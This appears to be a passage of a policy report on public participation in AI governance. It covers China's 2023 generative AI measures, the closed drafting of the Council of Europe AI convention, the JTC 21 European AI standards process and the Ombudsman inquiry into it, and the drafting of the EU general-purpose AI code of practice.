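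AI may also change what commenters ask for. Spangher and colleagues had several language models, the newest of them GPT-5, comment on 558 proposed US rules. Only 5% of GPT-5-mini's points opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's points. Most of the models also agreed less with labor unions than with any other group. Newer models may behave differently, but if they don't, commenters who rely on them will request more small edits and object less often to a draft's basic approach.

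### China's 2023 rules on generative AI

China has already taken a binding AI rule from public draft to final text. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI for public comment. The final version appeared in July and took effect on 15 August, according to Cai and Zhu's *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions* (2023). The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called the three-month turnaround unusually quick.

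China's rules on generative AI changed a lot in the three months between the draft and the final version. The draft covered all uses of generative AI, including research, and required providers to guarantee that their training data and outputs were truthful. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) reports that the final version dropped the guarantee and covered only services offered to the public in mainland China. According to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024), the data management obligations also became guidelines.

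China's regulators removed a restriction on profiling users and a requirement to check their real identities, according to Cooley's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They also added a section supporting innovation, which Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead China publishes interim generative AI measures* describes.

The final rules kept the main political and security controls. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people still had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Content still had to reflect "core socialist values".

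The final text was probably technically sounder. Nobody can guarantee that every sentence in a huge training set is true, or that a language model will never produce a false one, so the draft had required something providers could not deliver. The effect on protection is less clear, because the narrower scope left out systems that hospitals, government offices and factories use internally, where mistakes can also hurt people.

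Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, wrote that the regulators had substantially revised the measures on the basis of public feedback. Another plausible cause is the involvement of other agencies. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other government bodies joined it in issuing the final text. Library of Congress' *China* (2023) lists the state planning commission and the ministries for science and industry among them, and these bodies may have wanted a rule that was easier on developers.

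The political mood was also changing. On 12 July 2023, as the final measures came out, the newsletter Pekingnology reported that China's second-ranking leader had publicly shown support for big technology companies. The regulators might have relaxed the draft that month whatever the commenters said. Comparing the draft with the final measures cannot show whether the changes came from the comments or the political shift.

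Chinese regulators have since added to the measures with a national standard and labelling rules. The standard, from April 2025, sets criteria for the assessments before release, and the rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect that September. A general AI law has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023 but had not passed when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) appeared.

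## Whether excluding observers weakens a treaty

Governments negotiating a treaty don't have to invite public comments, so outsiders who want to change the text usually try to attend the meetings as non-voting observers. The Council of Europe's AI convention offers a rough before-and-after test of whether their presence matters. Observers attended the committee that planned the treaty, but states later negotiated the text in a group that excluded observers. Enough drafts are public to follow individual clauses through both periods.

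### How observers lost access to the drafting

From 2019 to 2021, a preparatory committee called CAHAI worked out what an AI treaty might contain. Civil society groups attended all its meetings and made suggestions, as Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes recall in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023).

A new committee took over in 2022 to negotiate the treaty itself. That September the United States proposed a drafting group limited to states that could later join the treaty and the EU. The ICC, a business organisation, attended as an observer. Its *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in favor and that the minutes presented the proposal as approved, although nobody had formally approved it. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*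 quotes a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that Washington had pressured the secretariat, which was keen for the United States to sign.

The official record, the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), differs on one point, stating that the committee did decide in September to set up the group. In January 2023, six organisations asked the committee to reconsider, or at least to let them observe the drafting silently. Four member states supported closer observation. But the UK and the EU suggested keeping the closed group, according to ICC, and the other countries then agreed.

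Observers could still attend the plenary, the meeting of the full committee. The chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, said a plenary would take place before and after each drafting session. Observers could propose wording before a session. Within a few days of the session, they would receive the new text and the reasons for the changes. They could then comment again, but they could not hear which government had asked for what.

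### The critics and the chair

Hickok and her co-authors argued that the decision went against the committee's own terms of reference. They wrote that the Council of Europe had welcomed civil society when it modernised its privacy convention, and that this had helped to shape the result. They also complained that many delegates now came from economic departments, because their governments were negotiating the EU AI Act at the same time. If so, the talks had lost human rights expertise from government delegations as well as from civil society.

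Eleven groups protested again that July, in Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023), because the states had shut them out of informal meetings as well as formal ones. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2023), seven members of the US Congress urged the Secretary of State to support civil society participation and a treaty that covered private companies.

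Schneider replied that involving outsiders had never meant opening every discussion to them. He pointed out that the first draft drew on CAHAI's work, which outsiders had influenced, and that the revised draft reflected comments from everyone, including observers. The organisers also made some adjustments, and the Council of Europe reported in October 2023 that the next drafting session would come before the plenary to give delegations outside the group a better chance to be heard.

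According to the treaty's explanatory report, the observers included 68 civil society and industry representatives (Council of Europe, 2024). That is a large number, but it covers the plenary, not the drafting group.

### Two clauses in six texts

Observers cared most about whether the treaty would cover private companies as fully as public bodies and whether governments could exempt AI they used for national security.

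| Text | Private companies | National security |
|---|---|---|
| CAHAI report, December 2021 | Same coverage as public bodies | Left open |
| Zero draft, June 2022 | Same coverage as public bodies | No general exemption |
| Revised zero draft, January 2023 | Still covered | No general exemption |
| Working draft, July 2023 | No separate mention | Exceptions that existing law already allows |
| Draft after second reading, December 2023 | Three options | Four options |
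| Final text, May 2024 | Each state chooses how to address the risks | Exempt |

CAHAI recommended equal coverage in the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). CAHAI left out national defence, because the organisation's founding statute excludes it, and thought national security needed more discussion. The chair's first full text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), followed this closely. It mentioned national security only as one of several grounds for restricting certain rights, such as the right to know that one is dealing with an AI system. Any restriction had to be necessary and proportionate.

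The chair's next version, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), kept both positions but was weaker in other ways. It dropped the zero draft's article banning certain uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring. It also now required companies providing services such as housing or employment to respect human rights only as far as existing law already required. The chair finished this version before the closed group began work on the substantive chapters, so the group cannot be responsible for those changes.

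The two clauses changed after the group's first reading. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) no longer mentioned private actors in its scope article, although the article's general wording could still include them. It also let states make exceptions to the treaty's principles for national security, if their domestic law and international obligations already allowed it. The chair had proposed both passages, and the committee had not yet discussed them.

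The disagreement was public by December, when the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft with three options for companies. The first would apply the treaty to any AI system that could interfere with human rights. The second would bind public authorities and ask states to take "appropriate steps" about companies. The third would cover both public authorities and companies but let states deal with companies gradually.

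The Council of Europe (2024) adopted a compromise in May. States must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. They must also "address risks and impacts" from other companies, but can do so by applying the treaty's principles or by "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, voluntary measures can be enough. If a labor ministry and a private employer used the same AI system to screen job applicants, the government would have to apply the treaty's principles to the ministry but could rely on a voluntary industry code for the employer.

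The final national security clause is also looser than most of the December options. Three of the four protected only "essential" security interests, and the final clause leaves that word out. The first option exempted an activity "if" it complied with international law, while the final clause exempts it "with the understanding that" it does, which reads more like an assumption than a condition. The explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, says that such activities must still comply and that ordinary policing stays within the treaty unless national security is at stake.

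Some other changes matched what the observers wanted. The eleven groups had asked for effective remedies, and the final article on remedies, unlike its equivalent in the July draft, gives people a way to complain to an authority. But a proposed article protecting whistleblowers and a provision on publishing information about efforts to reduce risks were both dropped after December.

### The closed group or the American signature?

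Both clauses became weaker after observers lost access, but the loss of access may not be the cause. Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell developed a method for this problem in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (2001). They warn against treating attendance or activity as proof of influence. Their method is to trace what a group told negotiators, look for a matching change in the negotiators' positions or the text, and then ask what would probably have happened without the group.

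In AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)*, four observer organisations praised the access they had been given to the committee, which finished in December 2021, before drafting was closed to observers. They also regretted "many Member States' clear intention to narrow the scope" of a future treaty. Two years of observer participation had not persuaded those governments. CAHAI's paper was still broad, but it wasn't binding, so a government that disliked it had little reason to block it.

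Later the main pressure came from states that might refuse to join. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), by the law firm Akin Gump, describes how talks stalled in January 2024. The United States wanted to limit the obligations to public bodies and threatened not to sign, as did Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK. During the January meeting, the software trade association SIIA wrote to the Secretary of State to oppose binding standards for private industry (*Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter*, 2024). But Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) had reported American pressure to weaken the treaty seven months earlier, so the American position did not begin with the letter.

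The United States, Canada and Japan were observers and had no vote either, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*. Unlike the campaigners, they could sit in the drafting group and could refuse to sign the treaty. A threat not to sign would have carried the same weight if campaigners had been watching.

The December draft was published before the last session, so lack of access to the text does not explain why the campaigners lost. Dozens of organisations used the draft to write ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*, which asked for equal coverage of companies and no blanket security exemption. They got neither. Journalists had also reported which governments opposed covering companies, so the closed group did not keep the most important positions secret.

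The wish for American and allied signatures therefore better explains the clause on companies. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) likewise attributes that clause to conflicting views and political pressure. Another plausible cause of the security exemption is the European Commission's wish to align the treaty with the EU AI Act, which excludes national security and defence. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* links the treaty's exemptions to that wish. European governments might have demanded the security exemption even if the United States had stayed away.

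Excluding observers may still have affected how much the text changed. An observer in the room could have objected when someone proposed deleting "essential", and a sympathetic government might have taken up the point. Campaigners who could quote a delegate's exact words might also have embarrassed a government at home, although this could have backfired if publicity hardens positions. Without a record of the drafting sessions, outsiders cannot tell who wanted the word removed or what they gave in return.

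A more basic weakness of the before-and-after comparison is that the states closed the drafting at the same time as they moved from an advisory paper to a binding treaty. Governments bargain harder over a binding text, so the clauses might have weakened at this stage even with observers present.

### What the compromise bought

All five governments that had threatened to stay out have signed. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more signatories, including three member states, have to ratify before the treaty binds anyone.

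The database records three declarations about private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them in full, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

These choices make it harder to judge how much protection the compromise removed. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors" and urged member states to apply it fully to companies. Governments that want strict rules can apply the treaty this way, so the flexible clause reduces protection mainly in states that would have accepted a strict treaty but chose the easier option when it was available.

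In return for that loss, the treaty could reach companies in the United States, where many of the largest AI developers are based, if the United States ratifies it. Even then, voluntary measures might satisfy the obligation. If the United States never ratifies, the negotiators will have weakened the clause and gained only a signature.

### Observers in other negotiations

Environmental treaties have given researchers more cases to compare. Corell and Betsill found that non-governmental organisations had more influence on the UN desertification convention than on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement. They later considered access rules alongside other conditions, such as the political stakes and whether a group had allies among the important states. The campaigners in the AI talks had formal access to the plenary, but the stakes were high and the states with the most leverage opposed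 them.

In *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (2018), Jonas Tallberg and colleagues argue that negotiators let outside groups in because the groups give them information in return, and that this exchange increases the groups' influence. They surveyed more than 400 non-governmental organisations involved in five international bodies and also interviewed officials. The survey relied on the groups' own estimates of their influence, which may be too high.

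The theory fits the AI treaty reasonably well. In the CAHAI years governments were still working out what the problems were, and human rights lawyers could tell them things they didn't know. By early 2024 the negotiators knew the options but had not agreed on which to adopt, and the campaigners could not reach that agreement for them. If that is right, observers should have the most influence early, when a committee is choosing its approach.

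Studies of the UN climate talks show why it is hard to say whether a process is open. Naghmeh Nasiritousi and Björn-Ola Linnér's *Open or closed meetings?* (2016) examines why non-state actors can attend some sessions and not others. A process can admit thousands of observers yet exclude them from the meeting that settles a clause. Tobias Böhmelt and colleagues have studied national delegations to the same talks, which sometimes include campaigners or business representatives. A group with a friendly government can therefore attend meetings that are closed to observers.

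Both practices make it harder to measure what observers achieve. As with other closed drafting, negotiators may choose privacy for the clauses that were already the hardest to agree on. And if the governments that bring campaigners along already want a strong treaty, the campaigners may have had no effect on their positions.

### ACTA and the price of secrecy

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) shows how secrecy can damage a treaty's chances of adoption. The United States, the EU, Japan and several other governments negotiated it between 2008 and 2010 to strengthen copyright and trademark enforcement. They kept the drafts confidential for most of that time. American officials did show the internet provisions to selected outsiders, many from companies and trade associations, who signed confidentiality agreements.

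Leaked drafts of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) raised fears that internet users could lose their connections over alleged copyright infringement. The negotiators published an official draft in April 2010, and the final text was milder on this point. But many people still distrusted the agreement, and large protests followed in European cities in early 2012. That July the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. Japan is the only signatory to have ratified ACTA, which never entered into force.

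Secrecy was only part of the reason for the defeat. Many opponents had read the final text and disliked what it required. But secrecy gave critics an extra argument, and people spent two years imagining the worst before the negotiators published a draft. The AI treaty's negotiators avoided some of this by publishing drafts during the talks, though they kept the drafting sessions closed.

### Keeping an industry out

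The tobacco convention is an example of excluding an industry to protect the rules that govern it. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted it in 2003, and it now has more than 180 parties. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco control policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary for regulation, and to do so transparently. Health campaigners did attend the treaty negotiations as observers, and they lobbied for a strong text.

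Governments had unusually good grounds for treating the two sides differently. In 2000 a WHO inquiry used tobacco companies' internal documents to show that they had worked to undermine the organisation's tobacco programme. Carpenter and Moss require this kind of evidence of deliberate industry action before anyone alleges regulatory capture. Health officials also lost little by excluding the companies, since they did not need manufacturers' help to know that smoking kills.

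The same approach would be harder to justify for AI because many uses of AI are beneficial and officials often depend on developers for information about how their models behave. Article 5.3 also has gaps. Some governments own tobacco companies, so banning outside lobbyists does not keep the industry's interests out of negotiations.

But Article 5.3 does deal with the lobbying of governments, which a closed drafting group doesn't prevent. The Council of Europe's group excluded the human rights organisations and companies such as Meta and Microsoft, which had attended the plenary. Companies and campaigners could both still lobby the governments in the group, as the software association and the members of Congress did when they wrote to the same Secretary of State. A rule modelled on the tobacco guidelines would make officials limit and disclose their contacts with developers in national capitals,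 where governments decide what their delegates will ask for.

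## Who writes the European AI standards

Company employees can join the drafting groups of JTC 21, the committee that writes the European AI standards, and write the text themselves. Academics, trade unionists and consumer advocates can do the same if they can find the time and money. Companies that wanted to change the AI treaty, by contrast, had to persuade a government.

These experts make unusually broad choices. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, so JTC 21 has to decide, for example, how representative a hiring system's training data must be. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) quotes Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), who asked how anyone can "technically translate human rights into standards".

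### From a legal duty to a cited standard

The European Commission starts the process with a request that lists the legal duties that need a standard. The 2023 request covered ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission issued an amended version in 2025, after the AI Act became law.

JTC 21 divides the work among five working groups. One coordinates, and the others cover operations (including quality and risk management), engineering, foundational and societal questions, and cybersecurity. Experts in these groups speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries.

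Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, says a draft often starts as an empty page and an open call for contributions. He told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies with an internal policy on the subject can submit it and so "set the frame". The company that gave the EPA a 300-page draft regulation had the same advantage.

The group circulates drafts among its members and revises them. It also prepares an annex that matches each clause to the part of the Act it supports. Commission officials said in November 2025 that they would check every requested standard before public enquiry, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

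During the public enquiry, anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body, even if they don't belong to it. According to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, 17 partner and liaison organisations, such as ETUC and the network of European equality bodies, can comment too. Four groups receive EU money to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. They cannot vote, but they can also submit a formal opinion, which every national body can see while voting is open, according to a presentation by CEN-CENELEC (2026).

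The working group then deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote. If the text passes, Commission officials assess it again and decide whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

EN 18286, the quality management standard, was the first to complete this process. Its working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC. The European enquiry was due to run for 12 weeks, until 22 January 2026, but the German standards body listed a comment period that ended in April. The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026 through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert.

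### What the experts cannot tell outsiders

CEN and CENELEC keep minutes and a list of JTC 21's members, but only on an internal platform. Under their rules, working documents should not leave the participating organisations. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gives data protection and copyright as the reasons.

Under the code of conduct, participants who use information that is not in the official minutes must also reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" unless they have consent. This seems to stop an expert from telling a journalist who made a particular remark, but not from saying who belongs to the committee. Some participants read the rule more strictly. One, from a non-profit organisation, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the confidentiality rules were too broad for them even to discuss who the members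 were.

The Commission points out that anyone who wants to see the minutes can register with a national body and ask to take part. They would then have to follow the rules on working documents, so a campaigner who joined could read the minutes but not show them to the people she campaigns for.

Five officials in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act can open JTC 21's folders on the platform. Yet when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for a working group's agendas and minutes in May 2025, the Commission replied that its digital department did not receive them "directly". The campaign group could have asked for a review but did not, so nobody has tested whether EU law on access to documents covers minutes that officials can read on another organisation's platform.

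JTC 21 is still more open than most standards committees. In autumn 2024 its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published a dashboard of several dozen projects, which he called "highly unusual". The committee also has a public website, and ETUC runs a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Outsiders can learn from these which drafts are late, but not who argued for or against a clause.

### Two counts of the same committee

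Many JTC 21 experts mention their work on LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory searched online and found 143 people who said they were involved. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

The committee's task group on inclusiveness, which ETUC leads, surveyed the committee's members in March 2025 and got different results. In February 2026, the European Commission told the EU's Ombudsman that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

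| Source | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory, January 2025 | 143 people found online | 55% from companies or consultancies |
| European Commission, January 2025 | More than 200 registered experts | Industry in the majority, no exact figure |
| JTC 21 questionnaire, launched March 2025 | Experts in the working groups | Civil society, authorities, academics and independents more than half |

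The Commission said in January 2025 that industry was still in the majority. The membership may have changed after that, or both counts could be correct for the same membership.

One reason is that Corporate Europe Observatory missed some members. If the committee had exactly 200 experts, 57 were missing from its count. The business share would then be 39% if none of the 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and 68% if all of them did. People who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may also differ from those who don't.

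It is also unclear how to classify consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them with companies because their clients may be companies, but a self-employed consultant filling in the questionnaire might have chosen "independent". If all 24 consultants were counted as independent, the company share of the 143 people would fall from 55% to 38%.

The Commission did not tell the Ombudsman how many experts had answered the questionnaire or how many were in each category, and the results are on the internal platform. Campaigners may have been keener than engineers to answer a survey about inclusiveness, which would overstate their share.

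An outsider would need a list of every member's employer and, for consultants, their clients to settle the question. Even the internal platform does not hold such a list. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked to inspect a list of names and affiliations when she opened her inquiry in September 2025, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission later gave her documents that included information from the standards organisations, but her inspection does not make them public.

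### Who has influence in the working groups

Even an accurate headcount could mislead, because one company's experts can join through several countries. A multinational with branches across Europe can pay to join each national body and then ask for a place in each delegation. Camille Dornier, who used to follow JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, recalled an expert defending a comment by someone from another country who worked for the same company. Another expert described finding out that people from seven countries who had made very similar points "all have the same line manager".

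That matters because working groups try to reach consensus, and if seven national experts seem to agree independently, others may give way. These accounts come from interviews by a campaign group that later filed the complaint against the Commission, so they are better evidence that the practice exists than of how common it is.

Corporate Europe Observatory's figures also complicate its claim that big technology companies dominate. More than half of the company representatives it found worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones. But most European companies had only one representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

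Other interests hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, one of the four EU-funded groups, leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the Act's requirements). The consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental group ECOS seems to follow the work without taking much part.

EU money pays for much of this. Small Business Standards receives an average of €1.65 million a year, ANEC €1.37 million, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. The total of about €4.2 million covers their work on all standards, not just AI. If one expert cost €200,000 a year, as in the invented hiring example, ETUC's grant would pay for fewer than two people across all its subjects.

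The Commission's evaluation of the standards system found that the grants covered most of these groups' costs. The groups still struggled with the time the work takes and a lack of specialist skills. More money could help with both, but someone would first have to find and train people who understand machine learning and discrimination law.

### The October 2025 shortcut

By autumn 2025 the AI standards were far behind schedule. In September the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC put new AI projects on hold unless the Commission had requested them. To speed up the work, they decided in October that a small drafting group would finish six late drafts, and that a draft could skip the formal vote if national bodies approved it at public enquiry.

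Limiting the group to experts who were already active avoids waiting for newcomers to catch up, but it favors people whose employers can spare them for long periods, which large companies can do more easily than charities. The other members of the working groups would receive the drafts "for information and final comments", so they could still object but would no longer write the text.

Skipping the formal vote could also lead national bodies to vote against drafts they mostly like at the enquiry stage. Comments on an approved draft are held for the next version, so a national body may have to vote no to get a mistake corrected before publication.

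Some experts in the working groups raised concerns, according to ETUC. The chair then worked with the group and project leaders on a plan that took these concerns into account in applying the measures.

CEN-CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary. It said the boards had consulted the EU-funded societal groups and had a duty to balance speed with inclusiveness, transparency and consensus. It also pointed to urgent demand for AI standards. Without a standard, companies have to work out for themselves what a phrase such as "appropriate" accuracy means, and they may reach different answers.

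It is less clear whether the shortcut addressed the cause of the delay. Commission officials told the committee in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. If so, having a few experts do the drafting might use their time better, but it would not increase the number of experts. The working group on datasets was still asking for contributions that month.

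Disagreement also took time. The group working on risk management had to go through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft. It hoped to finish by mid-December, but the draft didn't reach public enquiry until the following May. Some of the requests may have come from people protecting their companies and others from people who had found real faults, and a smaller group would have spent less time on both kinds.

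The argument from urgency has weakened since the boards acted. In July 2026, EU legislators postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated that October, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. JTC 21 may now have time to correct mistakes that commenters find at enquiry. According to iTeh Standards, national bodies seem to have held a formal vote on EN 18286 anyway.

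### What public enquiry has changed

It is hard to tell whether the public comments improved EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes what the standard covers and mentions that ANEC contributed "from the beginning", but it does not mention any change that came from the enquiry.

An outsider could compare the enquiry draft with the published standard to see what changed, but might not learn who asked for each change. American agencies would publish the comments and replies, but here the comments and the experts' replies are presumably working documents.

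More is known about changes before enquiry. In late 2025 Commission officials read the working draft on cybersecurity and decided that it would not qualify as a harmonised standard without improvements. The drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite, which it planned to finish before Christmas. If that was typical, the most important corrections come from Commission officials and committee members before the public first sees the text.

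The consumer group ANEC's long involvement in EN 18286 fits the same pattern. Its experts were already in the working group, so they could object to the draft before the enquiry. For a group with limited money, a place in the working group may be more useful than a good comment later.

### What the EU's court has decided

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice support the case for openness, though neither settles it.

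In 2016 the court ruled on a dispute between an Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, and its stone supplier. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law even though private organisations write them. One reason was that the Commission closely controls the process. The court referred to "detailed monitoring" of the standards organisations' work and to checks on the final drafts.

In the second case, two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the copyright of the organisations that sell them. In March 2024 the court ruled for the groups, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people should be able to read the law without paying for it.

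Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the same principles should apply while experts are writing a standard. The Commission disagrees. A standard has no legal effect until officials cite it in the Official Journal, so the Commission argues that drafts, minutes and agendas are not part of EU law and that the 2024 judgment does not cover them. The Commission also says that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, which it has to protect unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

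The Commission is probably right that the judgment itself does not give the public access to the minutes. But the court took no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. As Anjinho pointed out in April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the court did not rule out a separate public interest in seeing the minutes.

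Under the Commission's reading, the public's right to see a standard is also strongest when it is too late for the public to influence the standard. Job applicants could read the rules for hiring systems once they were in force, but not the discussions in which experts chose those rules.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It asked for minutes, affiliations and a better balance of interests, and it wanted consultants to name their clients. It suggested rules like those for the Commission's expert groups.

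The Commission had already told the campaign group that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced "or the way in which they produce it". Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the court's rulings. In its reply to her, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after drafting, but maintained that the technical content belonged to the standards organisations.

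The Commission also rejected the comparison with expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said that such a rule would exclude AI companies and their technical knowledge from JTC 21. That is a good objection to banning people with a stake in the result, but it does not apply to a public list of employers and clients, which would exclude nobody.

On 25 November 2026 Anjinho closed the case without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she was satisfied that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable and that officials carried out a "meaningful substantive review" before approving a standard. She also noted the Commission's efforts to bring in more civil society groups.

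The Ombudsman nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the standards organisations more transparent, and made several suggestions. The Commission does not have to follow them, because an Ombudsman cannot give binding orders. It does have some leverage over the standards organisations, since it writes the requests for standards, helps fund CEN and CENELEC, and decides whether to cite their standards.

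Her decision is about the Commission's conduct, not the quality of the standards. A lawful and properly supervised process can still favor the companies with the most experts.

### Can official review replace openness?

If Commission officials reliably catch weak drafts, as some evidence suggests they do, it may matter less that outsiders can't follow the discussions. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards against a checklist and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

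The Commission's most important intervention was to reject ISO/IEC 42001, the international AI management standard, for the quality management duty in Article 17 of the Act. Many companies would have found that standard convenient. Hallensleben said that global companies want European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones, and that many participants prefer "best practice" to enforceable requirements.

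The Commission objected that ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation. Suppose a hiring system unfairly rejects older applicants, who never find out why. The employer might see little risk to itself, since nobody is likely to complain. Under the AI Act, the harm to the applicants counts whether or not the employer suffers for it.

ISO/IEC 42001 also left out some of the duties in Article 17. BSI (2026), the British standards body, found nothing in it on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. Some other requirements appear only as optional controls. Even so, CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001 to enquiry as a European standard, but companies will need EN 18286 for the presumption of conformity under Article 17.

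Here official review clearly protected the public, even without published minutes. But officials are best placed to find this kind of mistake, because they could compare the standard with the law and see that "risk" meant something different in each.

Officials are less able to judge a choice that the law leaves open. The Act says that the risk remaining after a provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable". If a standard for hiring systems let the rate of wrongful rejections differ by ten percentage points between men and women, officials could check that the limit was clear and that a test for it was reproducible. But the Commission says it cannot interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements, so officials might have no basis for insisting on five points instead. Job applicants and employers would both have good reason to argue about that number.

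A standard can also satisfy a reviewer without preventing harm. In Shrishak's example, a company follows every required step for finding and reducing bias, and so complies with the law, but its system still discriminates. The Commission's checklist offers some protection because it calls for requirements on the product's design and properties. But Hallensleben has said that standards organisations tend to focus more on procedures than on results, which makes results harder to enforce.

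The reviewers' independence is another concern. The same AI Office unit that attends JTC 21's meetings and advises the experts also supplies reviewers for the finished text. The Commission says this helps it find problems early, whereas standards often failed late when it relied on outside consultants. Fewer late rejections could mean that the drafts are better, or that officials find it harder to reject a text they have spent years helping to shape, especially when the Commission is pressing for faster delivery.

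Officials also need an alternative when they reject a standard. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are inadequate, but in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead. Refusing to cite a standard would therefore probably mean more delay, and a committee that knows this has less reason to fear a refusal.

Outsiders could help with these weaknesses without attending meetings. If the Commission published its reviewers' comments alongside each enquiry draft, applicants, small companies and independent engineers could see which problems officials had found and concentrate on those the officials had missed. They could also check later whether the experts had fixed the problems. Individual experts could still speak freely in the working groups, because the comments would come from officials and concern the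 text.

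## What changed between drafts of the EU code of practice

The chairs who wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI published some of their reasoning while drafting it. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they used boxes under many clauses to explain what they had changed since the first draft, and in a few they named the group that had asked for the change. Outsiders can also compare three drafts with the final text of July 2025, so they can follow this code more closely than any of the European AI standards meant to succeed it.

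The final code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters cover general-purpose models broadly, while the safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, which the AI Act describes as having "systemic risk". In March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cited an estimate that about 25 models fell into this category. The drafters expected the chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies at any one time.

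### What each channel allowed

Everyone admitted to the process could comment in writing. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs count 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. Participants had 14 days to comment on the first draft, 27 days over Christmas for the second and 19 days for the third. The form for the first round, the European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), had a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5, a 2,000-character field (about 300 words) for comments on the whole draft, and separate questions on each section.

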